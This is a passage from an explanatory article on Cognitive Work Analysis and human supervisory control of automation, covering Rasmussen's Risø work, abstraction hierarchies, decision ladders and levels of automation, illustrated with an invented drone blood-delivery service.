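# Cognitive Work Analysis for human supervision of autonomous teams and assistive systems

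## Supervisory control and Cognitive Work Analysis: the background

Cognitive Work Analysis (CWA) is a method for studying and designing complex work, such as running a power station. An analyst models the limits within which people and machines have to act, whereas many other methods produce a correct sequence of steps for each job. Designers then build displays, teams and automation that leave people room to adapt within those limits. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues developed CWA for the operators of industrial plants in the 1960s and 1970s at Risø National Laboratory, a nuclear research centre in Denmark. Designers have since applied it to aircraft, hospitals, military teams, drones and AI.

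Much of this later work concerns supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automated systems, monitors them and intervenes when something goes wrong, instead of operating them directly. Supervisory control is common, and it is more difficult for the person than it appears.

### The supervisor's job

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, reported on a workshop that brought together Rasmussen and eight other experts the year before. They defined supervisory control in a strict sense and a broad one. In the strict sense, a supervisor sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer runs its own control loop, repeatedly measuring the process through sensors and acting on it without waiting for the person. The broad sense also includes computers that have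 no such loop and only condense data for a display or turn a short command into many detailed actions. The supervisor may not be able to tell whether the computer is running its own loop, because all the information comes through the computer.

The term "supervisory control" rests on an analogy with human staff. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarise the results for the manager. The simplest case in the workshop report is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing. Larger systems follow the same five-step cycle. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it while making small adjustments, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result to plan better next time.

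Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people can barely do the monitoring part of that cycle. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Operators must also check that the automation is doing the job well, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than they do.

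Taking over is harder still, because manual skills fade without practice, and an expert who has only monitored for a long time may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get that feel, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Something has probably also gone wrong with the process by then, so taking over requires more skill than usual.

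Sheridan and Hennessy observed that the layers of an automated system normally let a supervisor ignore the lower levels, which is efficient, but also make it very hard to work out the system's state when it behaves abnormally.

Psychologists call the result the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, studied it with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored knowledge. After the expert system failed, people who understood the situation poorly took longer to decide what to do. How much their understanding had declined depended considerably on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

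The same complaints have come back with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Their inattention is much the same as that of Bainbridge's operators, although it comes from seeing too many prompts rather than too few events. Designers could slow the machine to a pace a person can follow, but *Human-controllable AI* (2025) points out that a slower or narrower system loses some of the value that made people want it. Bainbridge had already encountered this trade-off in process plants.

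Written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so the operator has to notice the gaps and fill them. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Supervisors matter most in events that no designer foresaw, as Rasmussen had concluded in the 1960s from reading accident reports.

### Risø and the accident records

In the early 1960s, Rasmussen's group in Risø's electronics department worked on the reliability of reactor instruments. According to Naikar's *Cognitive Work Analysis* (2011), the group could design extremely reliable hardware but found that accidents still happened. Kant's *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations* (2016) gives two reasons why better equipment could not prevent these accidents: designers cannot work out every combination of rare faults in advance, and extra equipment for very rare faults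 may cost too much. A person on the spot can improvise, but can also misread an unfamiliar situation, and a Risø report that Kant quotes calls the human element "the imp of the system".

*Man-machine communication in the light of accident record* (Rasmussen, 1969) reviewed 29 serious nuclear accidents that a journal had reported between 1959 and 1965. Fifteen happened at reactors, nine at chemical plants that treated radioactive material, and five in hot cells, the shielded rooms for handling it. Human error started roughly three quarters of the accidents. Simple slips mattered in only three, presumably because designers had foreseen slips and guarded against them. Most of the accidents began outside routine operation, for instance during experiments or maintenance. Rasmussen judged that in nearly all 29, the operators could have chosen and carried out the right action if they had known the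 actual state of the system.

Reactors often shut down automatically after an error, but aircraft cannot, so Rasmussen also reviewed about a hundred air accidents to see whether the pattern changed. Simple slips again played a small part. Most failures came from people in complex, unusual situations, typically landings in bad weather. Naikar's summary combines the two sets of cases and applies the three-quarters figure to all of them, but Rasmussen gave that figure, and the "nearly all", only for the nuclear cases.

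Twenty-nine cases is not many, and Rasmussen said he drew general points from them by subjective judgement. The claim that operators would have coped if they had had better information is also a guess, made by someone who knew how each case ended. The paper makes a useful comparison with a British reporting system that logged small faults as well as large ones, where only 10 per cent were attributed to people. Rasmussen took the difference to mean that designers foresee technical faults better than human ones, so human ones are more likely to become accidents.

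His findings on procedures are perhaps the most interesting for what came later. In about a third of the nuclear cases, somebody had not followed a prescribed procedure. Such procedures guarded against rare dangers but hindered routine work, so operators tended to "improve" them, which used up the safety margin. Managers usually respond with stricter discipline. Rasmussen wanted them to first try giving operators adequate information, since plants have operators partly because they can adapt.

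The group then studied how skilled people think at work. In one field study, described by Naikar, six technicians thought aloud while looking for faults in eight types of electronic instrument. The researchers recorded 45 cases and analysed 30 in detail. The technicians kept shifting between an instrument's purpose and its physical parts, and between the whole and its components. This pattern became the basis of the abstraction hierarchy, CWA's model of the things that people work on. In his early report on these experiments, Rasmussen observed that the technicians mostly ran through sequences of simple, familiar tests and seldom reasoned from the physics of the circuit, as a development engineer has to. A display designed around how engineers think may therefore not suit technicians.

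*Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* (Vicente, 2001) lists two field studies of professionals and analyses of more than 645 reports of human error among the Risø group's work. The researchers later studied libraries, hospitals and manufacturing companies as well, and *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis* (Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt, 1990) drew on all of these. Naikar reports two weaknesses that Vicente saw in the Risø programme. The group had developed its concepts from observation and tested few of them rigorously in experiments, and it was unclear whether the concepts would hold for systems unlike the ones they were based on.

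### Constraints and the formative approach

In CWA, a constraint is a limit on behaviour that people and machines must respect for the system to work. Some constraints make an action impossible, such as pushing more water through a pipe than it can carry. Others make an action unacceptable because it would defeat the system's purpose. Naikar emphasises that actors (the people or automated systems that do the work) can usually choose among many workable sequences of action and many strategies within these constraints.

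Most studies of work produce either a normative model, which prescribes how people should do a job, or a descriptive model, which records how they do it now. CWA produces a formative model, which sets out the constraints that any workable way of doing the job must satisfy, so it also covers ways nobody has tried yet.

For a drive across country, turn-by-turn directions are normative, a log of the routes drivers took last month is descriptive, and a road map marked with bridge weight limits is formative. When a flood closes the main road, the directions are useless and the log may not be much better. The map still works, although reading it takes more effort than following directions.

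*Cognitive Work Analysis Across the System Life Cycle*, a chapter on the method in aviation, makes the same point in terms of boundaries. The analyst identifies the properties of the workplace and the workers that limit how the two might reasonably interact, without specifying a sequence of actions. *Methodology Comparison for Designing a Decision-making Support System* (Reitsma, van Paassen and Mulder, 2019), which concerns flight and control systems, gives the practical reason. Nobody can write a complete list of tasks, because it would need an entry for every condition that could arise, and in an unanticipated event operators have to redefine their tasks from the features of their surroundings.

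Formative models appeal to designers of systems that do not exist yet. Designers cannot observe people working with such a system, but they can already analyze its purposes and the physical laws it must obey.

### The five phases

CWA sorts constraints into five groups, and the analyst studies each in a separate phase. The phases start with the work environment and move towards the person doing the work.

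| Phase | Question for the analyst | Modelling tool |
|---|---|---|
| Work domain analysis | What purposes, laws, functions and resources do the actors work with, whatever the task or event? | Abstraction hierarchy, or an abstraction-decomposition space, which also divides the whole into parts |
| Control task analysis | What needs doing, and in which situations? | Decision ladder, a diagram of the information steps in a decision |
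| Strategies analysis | In what different ways can actors do it? | Information flow map |
| Social organisation and cooperation analysis | How can actors divide and coordinate the work? | The same models as in the three phases above |
| Worker competencies analysis | What do people's mental abilities and limits allow? | Skills, rules and knowledge taxonomy |

In the car journey example, the work domain includes the reason for the trip, the roads and the fuel. Choosing a route and refuelling are control tasks. Strategies for choosing a route include following road signs, remembering last year's trip and using a satellite navigator. Social organisation concerns who drives and who navigates, and whether the navigator is a passenger or a machine. Worker competencies cover what a driver can see, remember and work out at speed. Each of the five phases rules out some options, and the driver can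 safely improvise among those that remain.

Naikar wrote in 2011 that the guidance on how to carry out the phases of Cognitive Work Analysis still needed much more work, especially for the four that follow work domain analysis.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

The last row of the table refers to Rasmussen's division of human behaviour into three kinds, which he published in its mature form in 1983. Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious control, in a continuous loop of perceiving and acting, as when a driver steers round a bend. In rule-based behaviour, a familiar cue brings up a familiar response, such as stopping when the light turns red. Knowledge-based behaviour is slow, step-by-step reasoning from a mental model of the situation. A driver needs it to estimate how long the trip to an unfamiliar town will take, given the distance and expected traffic.

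Kant traces part of this thinking to the French writer Xavier de Maistre, who described human nature as a soul and a beast in one system. De Maistre was toasting bread with tongs and let his mind wander. A burning log fell against the tongs and heated them, and his hand reached for them out of habit. Rasmussen saw operators in a similar position, because habit lets them work quickly but also lets them skip a step without noticing.

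A more serious failure occurs when a situation calls for reasoning and the person keeps applying a rule. Rasmussen's example in 1969 was the astronomer Lalande, who mapped the same patch of sky twice in 1795 and found that one star had moved. Lalande crossed out the first observation and put a question mark beside the second. The "star" was Neptune, which astronomers did not recognize as a planet for another half century. Rasmussen thought Lalande was collecting numbers by a formal routine and had stopped thinking about the physical system behind them. An operator who dismisses a strange reading as an instrument fault does the same, and Rasmussen had found that operators in the reactor accidents typically distrusted readings that pointed to a rare but dangerous state.

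### Ecological interface design

Ecological interface design (EID) is a way of designing displays that makes the constraints of the work domain visible. The name refers to the ecological psychology of James Gibson, who studied how people perceive their actual surroundings. In *Coping with human errors through system design* (1989), Rasmussen and Vicente set out to support skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour with one display. Skills and rules cost people less effort, so the display should let them rely on these wherever they can, and it should still help them reason when something new happens. Naikar gives three design principles:

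1. For skill-based behaviour, people should be able to act directly on the objects on the display.
2. For rule-based behaviour, each constraint of the work domain should correspond to one visible form on the display, and each form to one constraint.
3. For knowledge-based behaviour, the display should preserve the information and the relationships in the model of the work domain, so that operators have a mental model in front of them and need not carry all of it in their heads.

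A conventional panel for a water tank with one pipe in and one pipe out might show the inflow, outflow and level as three numbers. An ecological display could draw the two flows as bars, one above the other, with a line joining their ends. The line is vertical when the flows match and leans when they differ, so the operator can see at a glance that the level must be rising or falling. Dragging the end of a bar would adjust the corresponding valve. Matched flows should keep the level steady, so if the line is vertical and the level keeps dropping, the operator can see that either the tank has a leak or a sensor is wrong, even without a procedure for leaks.

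The picture in this example depends on the sensors, and Naikar counts missing, noisy and broken sensors among the unsolved problems of EID. However, experimenters have compared ecological displays with conventional ones under controlled conditions. Naikar could not report similar evidence for the uses of CWA beyond displays.

### How CWA differs from task analysis

Hierarchical task analysis has been in common use longer than CWA and is more popular. The analyst starts from a goal and breaks it down into subgoals and operations, in as much detail as the purpose requires. Each operation has a goal, an input that triggers it, an action, and feedback that ends it. The resulting tree shows what people do, or should do, to reach a known goal.

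*Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2018), an essay on work and task analysis, describes cognitive task analysis as a specification of mental activities such as remembering, planning and deciding. The essay opens with Herbert Simon's remark that an ant is a simple creature whose path looks complicated mostly because the ground is complicated. Someone who wants to understand the path should therefore study the ground. CWA takes this approach and begins by analysing the environment in which people work.

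In practice the contrast is less sharp. CWA grew out of watching people at work, and its second and fifth phases deal with tasks and mental abilities. Task analysis also has real advantages where the work is predictable. A crew that has to shut down a burning engine needs a short list of actions in the right order, and an account of all the possibilities would only slow it down. CWA is worth the effort when the list does not fit the event, but the effort is considerable. Naikar, who has spent much of her career on the method, concedes that it is challenging to learn and to perform well. When analysts have applied hierarchical task analysis and the abstraction hierarchy to the same problem, they have obtained different and complementary information from each, so some designers of ecological displays have begun to take requirements from both.

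## Building a model of the work domain

In work domain analysis, the first phase of Cognitive Work Analysis, an analyst describes what people and machines work on, apart from any particular task or event. The founding books gave only "hints" about how to do this, and most people who could do it had helped develop the method or learned it from someone who had. Australian defence projects needed more analyses than those people could supply, so Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005) set out a nine-step procedure in *Work Domain Analysis*. It produces an abstraction hierarchy, a five-level model of the work domain that runs from purposes down to physical form.

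### The troubleshooting study

The levels go back to Rasmussen and Jensen's 1973 report of their study of technicians looking for faults in electronic instruments. According to Naikar, they drafted a set of codes for what a technician was thinking about and applied it to transcripts of the technicians thinking aloud. They changed the codes wherever a transcript did not fit, and when no more changes were necessary, they coded the transcripts with the final set.

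Rasmussen combined the results with a similar study of a power plant and with earlier psychological work on problem solving. When people shifted between thinking about purposes and thinking about physical parts, they usually also shifted between the whole system and a single component. On a grid with levels of abstraction down the side and levels of detail across the top, most of the reasoning lies along the diagonal. In one published trace, a technician repairing computer equipment observed both that nothing was reaching the tape or disk and that a part looked burnt.

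People took different paths across the grid, even when solving the same problem, but every path fitted on it. This matters for CWA because a model for unforeseen events needs room for reasoning that nobody predicted. The fit is weak evidence, though, because the researchers had adjusted their codes until the transcripts fitted, and a grid that runs from purpose to physical form and from whole to part could hold almost any thought about a machine. The diagonal pattern is more informative because people could have reasoned otherwise. Naikar and colleagues report that Vicente's group found the same pattern in 1995.

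### Purpose, boundary and sources

In an invented example, one supervisor and six drones carry blood from a central hospital to four clinics, the farthest 18.5 km away. The analyst first writes down the purpose of the analysis, which here is to find out what information the supervisor needs to keep deliveries going when something unexpected happens. If the purpose were to choose between two makes of drone, the analyst would need much more detail about the aircraft and less about the clinics. The analyst then checks the budget and schedule, which may force a narrower question.

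The analyst next draws a boundary around the work domain. No boundary is simply correct, because things outside it will always affect things inside it. Naikar and colleagues pass on Rasmussen's advice to draw it where few connections cross it, so that a change to one thing inside mostly affects other things inside. This is fairly easy for a nuclear power plant, which is almost a closed system. A naval force is open on all sides, and analysts who modelled one recommended making the analysis as broad as possible.

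The invented service is open too. The supervisor's problem is to get blood to patients, and the hospital's blood bank, the landing pads, the clinic staff who unload the boxes and the hospital van that could take a box by road all affect how the supervisor can solve it. They therefore belong inside the boundary, although an analyst might draw it around only the drones because they are the new and interesting part.

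The fourth step is to judge what kind of constraint mostly governs the system. A chemical plant's behaviour depends largely on the laws of nature, while a university's depends on rules, values and people's intentions. In the invented service, physics determines how far a drone can fly and medical policy determines which clinic gets blood first, so the analyst needs to learn about both.

Analysts use documents and general observation before they ask busy experts for interviews, because these sources take less effort. Policy papers and senior managers are most useful for the top two levels of the model, training manuals and team leaders for the middle level, and engineering documents and technicians for the bottom two. Relying only on the people who do the work is risky. When a job has become routine, they may no longer think about the constraints behind it, or they may give reasons for a practice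 other than the original ones. They may also know only the equipment functions they use every day.

Observation has a similar weakness, because it covers only what happened while someone was watching. In 2024, Lintern and Zhang used work domain analysis to study automated driving. Earlier research on drivers and automation had relied on analyzing individual accidents and watching people drive.

Nobody can observe the invented service, because it does not exist. For such cases, Naikar and colleagues recommend table-top analysis, in which experts from different fields work through a problem together. A drone pilot, a battery engineer, a transfusion nurse and a hospital manager could discuss what they would do if the wind picked up while two boxes of blood were in the air. They would not need to know how the service will run.

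### The five levels

The analyst sorts the material into categories and the categories into levels. The levels have two sets of names. Rasmussen developed the older set for process plants and later proposed the newer one, which makes more sense for hospitals and offices. Both are still in use, so the table gives the older names in brackets.

| Level | Question for the analyst | Entries for the invented blood service |
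|---|---|---|
| Functional purposes (same in both sets) | Why does the system exist, and what does the outside world demand of it? | Usable blood at the clinics when patients need it; compliance with aviation and blood-safety rules |
| Values and priority measures (abstract functions) | By what criteria do people judge progress and set priorities? | Delivery time relative to medical urgency; blood temperature; energy reserve on landing; risk to people on the ground |
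| Purpose-related functions (generalised functions) | What functions does the system need in order to meet its purposes? | Blood storage; transport; separation of aircraft; communication with clinics; maintenance |
| Object-related processes (physical functions) | What can the physical objects do, and within what limits? | Lift and thrust; storage and release of electrical energy; drift and change of ground speed in moving air; insulation; carriage by road |
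| Physical objects (physical form) | What objects are there, what are they like and where are they? | Six airframes, batteries, chargers, insulated boxes, landing pads, a van, the terrain, the wind |

Analysts disagree about whether five is the right number of levels. Rasmussen once suspected that the five levels were a by-product of studying thermodynamic systems, but later became convinced that they were necessary and sufficient. Vicente saw no reason why every system should need the same five. Most published models have five levels, and a few have three or four. Naikar and colleagues settle on five because analysts in many fields have found them useful, but this practical argument does not resolve the disagreement. They also advise renaming the levels to suit the experts who will check the model. Some models of the patient's body, for instance, use "balances" and "anatomy" as level names.

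People often confuse the third and fourth levels. In a dishwasher, the flow of water is a process, and washing is the function that people use it for. People also use the same flow for rinsing, and in an emergency it could provide drinking water. A process changes only if the objects change, but people have some choice about what to use the process for.

### Tracing the links

Means-ends links connect neighbouring levels. From any entry, the analyst asks "why?" to move up and "how?" to move down. Here are three chains from the invented service, starting at the bottom:

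- **Battery:** the battery stores and releases energy, which makes transport possible. Transport affects the energy reserve on landing and the delivery time, and through them whether blood arrives when patients need it.
- **Wind:** moving air changes a drone's speed over the ground, and so affects transport, delivery time and energy reserve, and the same purpose at the top.
- **Insulated box:** insulation slows the warming of the blood during storage and transport. This keeps the blood within its temperature limits, so that it is still usable on arrival.

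The first two chains meet at transport, and a small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that the invented drones fly at 70 km/h through the air, that a full battery lasts 40 minutes at that speed, and that the hospital wants at least 8 minutes of charge left on landing. For a clinic at distance *d*, with airspeed *v* and a wind *w* blowing along the route, the flight there and back takes

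*d*/(*v* − *w*) + *d*/(*v* + *w*)

In still air, the 37 km round trip to the farthest clinic takes a little under 32 minutes, which leaves just over 8 minutes of charge. In a 20 km/h wind, the drone covers the ground at 50 km/h one way and 90 km/h the other, so the trip takes about 34.5 minutes and leaves 5.5 minutes of charge. The tailwind does not make up for the headwind, because the drone spends longer flying against the wind than with it. A supervisor who sees a full battery on one gauge and a moderate wind on another could easily miss the reduced reserve.

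Asking "how?" about transport then brings up the alternatives. The van could take the box, or somebody at the clinic could fit a fresh battery before the drone flies back. The model has to distinguish means that people must combine, such as a charged spare battery and a person to fit it, from means that they can choose between, such as the van and the drone. Several ends can also compete for one means, as when two clinics need the same van. Naikar and colleagues point out that if every end had exactly one means, the work would be fully determined and nobody would have to make decisions.

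No diagram of a work domain contains every link. Designers know the links they built in, but people invent others when they are short of options, so a missing line does not prove that something is impossible.

### Adding wholes and parts

The analyst can also divide the system into parts and describe each part at the five levels of abstraction. This produces an abstraction-decomposition space, the grid from the troubleshooting study. In the invented service, the levels of detail might be the whole service, its sites and vehicles, and their components.

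Naikar and colleagues recommend dividing the system itself (a house into rooms, and rooms into their contents) and then building a separate hierarchy for each part. At the level of functions, the whole invented service transports blood, a single drone follows a route and a battery supplies power. In earlier projects, they tried splitting the entries instead of the system and found that this worked only at the level of physical objects. An analyst who tries to divide "cooking" into parts ends up with kinds of cooking, steps in a recipe or a list of pans.

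Few projects need every cell of the grid. The cells on the diagonal are usually worth filling because they match how people tend to think. The analyst can add others if they contain something new that the project needs. Even an analyst who wants only a plain hierarchy should sketch the grid first, because doing so helps keep each level to one degree of detail.

### Common faults and the expert review

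Most faults in a model are visible if the analyst knows what to look for.

| Fault | How it might look in the invented service | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks instead of functions | "Check battery", "load box", "launch" | The entries make sense only in a certain order |
| Instances instead of categories | "Two units of blood to the north clinic" | Tomorrow's orders would need new entries |
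| Extra detail instead of a new level | "Transport" with "transport by air" below it | The lower entry is a kind of the upper one, not a means to it |
| Mixed detail within a level | "Drones" next to "batteries" | One entry is a part of another |
| A boundary around the machine alone | "Safe flight" as the highest purpose | Asking "why?" leads to something outside the model |

Listing tasks is the most damaging mistake, because it turns the model back into a procedure. Vicente distinguishes resources from the actions that use them. A furnace and a fireplace are resources for getting warm that remain available whatever happens, so they belong in the model. Going down to the basement and lighting the fire is also a means of getting warm, but it is one way of using a resource, so the analyst should leave it for the later phases.

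The boundary fault is harder to spot, because a model of the drones alone can be correct in every detail. The analyst may notice it only after asking experts how they would handle a grounded fleet. The nurse would probably mention the van straight away, which the model omits.

One of the nine steps is a formal review with experts. The analyst shows them one part of the model at a time, explains it in the language of their work, and asks whether they agree with it and whether anything is missing. Engineers are better placed to check the lower levels, and policy makers the upper ones. A glossary helps because two people can read a short entry such as "transport" differently.

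If the experts object to the structure of the model, the analyst goes back to the original notes and recordings. If these don't settle the matter, Naikar and colleagues suggest collecting more evidence from people who did not take part in the review. The analyst then either revises the model or shows the objectors the data behind it. The ninth and last step is to test the model with accounts of real situations that the analyst did not use to build it.

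### Where the automation belongs

For supervisory control, the most important choice is how to represent the automation. An analyst can treat it as part of the work domain, as an actor that works on the domain alongside people, or as a system that needs its own model.

Vicente defined the work domain independently of any worker or automation. In a power plant, the pumps, pipes and water are the domain, and operators and automatic controllers both act on it. Designers can therefore move a job from a person to a machine without redrawing the model. But the supervisor of an automated system spends much of the day dealing with the automation, so a model that excludes it leaves out much of what the supervisor has to understand.

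Naikar and colleagues observe that Rasmussen and Vicente both included categories of staff in some of their models. In their view, people and automation belong in the model if somebody supervises them or has to take them into account when solving a problem. The analyst should enter what these people and systems can and cannot do, and leave their step-by-step behaviour to later phases. Naikar and colleagues add that the question needs more research.

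Amelink (2010), in *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, a doctoral thesis in aerospace engineering at Delft, included automation in the work domain only if it already exists and designers can take it for granted. Examples of this "fixed" automation are the fuel injection in a car and the motor that holds a drone's control surface at a set angle. It belongs in the domain because everything the designers add will depend on how it behaves. Automation they have yet to design stays outside, with the human operator, so that they can study the domain before deciding what the new automation should do.

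This works for one layer of automation, but modern systems have several layers, each controlling the one below. Amelink encountered this problem while analysing an automatic flight control system that manages an aircraft's speed and height together through its total energy. Some of the constraints came from physics and others from the designers, such as a rule about obeying speed instructions from air traffic control. In a single abstraction hierarchy, the energy principles were hard to pick out from everything else. Amelink therefore divided the system into nested control problems, or "levels of control sophistication", and gave each its own abstraction hierarchy.

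The method had a fuller trial in SmartUAV, a system for controlling several small drones from a laptop. Amelink separated six levels, and each one depends on those below it:

1. **Flight:** the aircraft can stay in the air.
2. **Flight control:** it is stable and flies in the direction it receives as a command.
3. **Aviate:** it keeps to safe airspace and avoids collisions.
4. **Navigate:** it follows a flight plan through a series of waypoints.
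5. **Mission:** it does something useful at its destination, such as pointing a camera at a target.
6. **Joint mission:** several drones work together.

Whatever the designers automate at one level becomes part of the domain for the level above. Separating the levels also makes gaps easier to see. If nobody automates collision avoidance, the operators have to do it themselves or fly in airspace closed to other traffic.

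The trial is encouraging but limited. More than ten people worked on SmartUAV over more than four years, and most of them were more interested in the engineering than in human factors. The analysis affected the overall structure more than the detailed design. Amelink found that the analysis helped the team understand where the design's complexity came from but did not reduce it. Designers also cannot always work on one level at a time. In the flight control system, they had to match numerical settings across all the levels to keep the energy calculations consistent.

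Amelink also left the joint mission level, which matters most to a supervisor of several drones, largely as a placeholder. Fuchs, Borst and colleagues later started from it in *An Ecological Approach to the Supervisory Control of UAV Swarms* and combined several levels in one small hierarchy for four surveillance drones.

People can be part of the domain in the same way as fixed automation. Amelink's last case was sailboat racing, which has almost no automation. A tactician can plan only the manoeuvres that the crew can carry out, so the crew's performance is both a resource and a limit for everyone making decisions at a higher level. The clinic staff in the invented service are the same kind of resource and limit for the supervisor, who can count on a battery change only if someone at the clinic knows how to do it.

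Mazaeva and Bisantz give the automation its own model in *On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis*. They built separate abstraction hierarchies for an automated camera and for its automated components. They then analysed the same camera in the more usual way, with a decision ladder, which showed how the camera's automatic actions alternate with the photographer's. The hierarchies showed which components the automation uses for control and how these serve its purposes, which the ladder alone would not normally have revealed. Mazaeva and Bisantz concluded that operators need this information too. However, they studied only one camera and did not test whether people use a camera better when its design draws on both analyses.

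These answers are compatible because they suit different pieces of automation. In the invented service, the autopilot that keeps a drone on course already exists, so its abilities and limits go into the domain. The hospital also wants software that assigns drones to orders. Until somebody designs that software, the best approach is to treat it as an actor outside the domain, because the hospital may decide to leave some of the assigning to the supervisor.

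Once the software exists, the supervisor has to understand it as well, so the software needs its own hierarchy. If it estimated range from battery charge alone, it would still send a drone to the farthest clinic in a 20 km/h wind, and the drone would return with less than the required reserve. The software's hierarchy would link the range estimate to the battery but not to the wind, and an analyst who compared it with the domain model could find the mistake before the first flight.

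## Mapping decisions and dividing them between people and automation

A model of the work domain shows what a supervisor has to work with, such as the batteries, the wind and the van in the invented blood service, but not what the supervisor has to decide, which is the subject of control task analysis, the second phase of Cognitive Work Analysis. The analyst identifies recurring decisions and the situations in which they arise, and draws a decision ladder for each. At first the ladder does not specify who takes each step, so the analyst can use it to compare ways of dividing a decision between a person and a machine.

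### The decision ladder

Rasmussen (1974), in *The human data processor as a system component*, built the ladder from observations of a power plant start-up and from recordings of operators thinking aloud. The recordings were hard to use because skilled operators mostly reported their conclusions and seldom how they reached them. Rasmussen therefore used the steps a novice would need as the basic sequence and described skilled work as jumps within it.

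The ladder alternates between states of knowledge and the mental activities that lead from one state to the next. A person climbs the left side to find out what is happening, decides at the top what matters most, and comes down the right side to plan and act. Analysts now commonly use eight states of knowledge. The table gives an example from the invented service, in which a drone has just left for the farthest clinic when the wind rises to 20 km/h. The round trip would now cut into the reserve that the hospital requires, and if the wind keeps rising, the drone may not get back.

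| State of knowledge | Question for the supervisor | Answer in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Does anything need attention? | The wind has passed a warning limit |
| Information | What is going on? | Wind speed and direction, battery charge, the drone's position, the order on board |
| System state | What lies behind it? | The drone can reach the clinic but cannot return with the required reserve |
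| Options | What are the choices, and what would each one lead to? | Turn back; fly on and change the battery at the clinic; fly on and keep the drone there until the wind drops |
| Goal | Which purpose comes first? | A patient is bleeding, so delivery matters more than having the drone back on time |
| Target state | What condition should the system be in? | Blood at the clinic, and the drone on the ground there with a fresh battery |
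| Task | What has to change? | The return flight has to wait for a battery change |
| Procedure | How, and in what order? | Call the clinic, confirm that someone can fit the battery, then change the flight plan |

For each step, the analyst asks what a person would have to know to complete it, and the answers become requirements for the display.

How far someone has to investigate depends on the purpose. Rasmussen pointed out that an operator protecting a plant first needs to know which balance is upset, for instance that more heat is going in than coming out. Reducing the power restores the balance whatever the cause, so the operator can look for the faulty part once the plant is stable. The supervisor in the example likewise has to know straight away that the drone is short of energy, but can wait until after the landing to check whether an ageing battery made the shortage worse.

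Rasmussen called this sequence very idealised, since real mental activities overlap and people often go back a step. But he thought "a crude model is better than no model", because designers were building displays with or without a theory.

### Shortcuts

Trained operators rarely go through every step, and they skip steps in two ways. In a shunt, a mental activity leads directly to a state of knowledge further along the ladder. An experienced supervisor might glance at the map and see that a drone needs a battery change, without first collecting separate readings. In a leap, one state of knowledge brings up another by association, as when "short of reserve" immediately suggests "call the clinic". According to Rasmussen, people start to reason consciously only when they notice that they are unsure.

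An operator with a good feel for the process may skip the bottom of the ladder, sensing that it is time to act and starting with a task already in mind. In an automated plant, that feel easily stops matching the process, as Bainbridge also noted, so a supervisor who gets a warning signal may have to work through the whole ladder when time is shortest.

Shortcuts also narrow attention. The highly trained operators in Rasmussen's records hardly read their instruments any more. They guessed the state of the plant and checked the panel only to confirm or reject the guess. This is fast and usually works, but it makes an unexpected change easy to miss. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, therefore saw a good case for displays that push even experienced operators towards the full sequence when a hasty response would be risky.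 A supervisor who has ordered a battery change on every windy day this month could go straight from the alert to the procedure. If the only person at the clinic who can fit a battery is off sick, the supervisor needs to see that while the drone can still turn back.

### Different ways of doing one task

The ladder shows that somebody has to identify the state of the system, but there may be many ways to do so. Strategies analysis, the third phase, describes these ways, usually with an information flow map for each. The idea is already present in Rasmussen's 1974 report, which lists four ways for an operator to work out what is wrong. Applied to the invented drone, they would be:

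- **Recognition:** the readings look like those from last Tuesday, when a drone came back almost empty.
- **Tracing through the layout:** the supervisor checks the weather stations along the route one by one to find where the wind is strong.
- **Tracing cause and effect:** a headwind lowers ground speed, so the flight takes longer and uses more charge.
- **Guessing and testing:** the supervisor suspects the wind and checks whether other drones on similar headings are also slow.

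Recognition takes almost no effort but depends on having seen the pattern before. Tracing cause and effect works in new situations but is slow, perhaps too slow with six drones in the air. The choice of strategy depends on working conditions, training and the operator's goal. A display that shows only a calculated reserve would support none of the four strategies very well, because each needs different information.

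### Lists and levels

Designers were dividing work between people and machines long before they had decision ladders. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what people do better and what machines do better, and later researchers kept updating it. The list is quick to use and stops designers from giving people jobs that plainly suit a machine, such as fast arithmetic. But it soon goes out of date as machines improve, and it rests on the assumption that designers can hand over each function without affecting the rest of the work.

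Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale replaced the either-or choice between person and automation with ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 4 it suggests one, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 10 it decides and acts without any input from the person. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues refined this scale in 2000 by separating four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A system can have a high level of automation at one stage and a low level at another. The degree of automation rises as automation does more within a stage or extends to later stages.

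The levels give designers and experimenters a shared vocabulary, but they are less useful for working out what a person needs. Level 6, for example, gives the supervisor time to veto but does not specify what the supervisor has to see to use that time well. Jamieson and Skraaning, who design displays and test them in experiments, question how much the levels help designers and prefer to build knowledge from prototypes and experiments in complex workplaces. A single level is also too coarse for a whole mission. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* recommends analysing the mission first and then matching the automation to each part, because flying between areas calls for different automation from circling over a target.

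CWA starts from the demands of the work. According to *Integrated System Design*, a fixed set of schemes for dividing the work can cover only the events that designers anticipated. It recommends identifying which demands the automation can handle in any situation and which people can also handle them, then working out what interaction this requires. How to support that interaction then matters more than the level of autonomy. The later phase on social organisation covers how to model the possible divisions of work among several people and machines.

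### The designer as a third party

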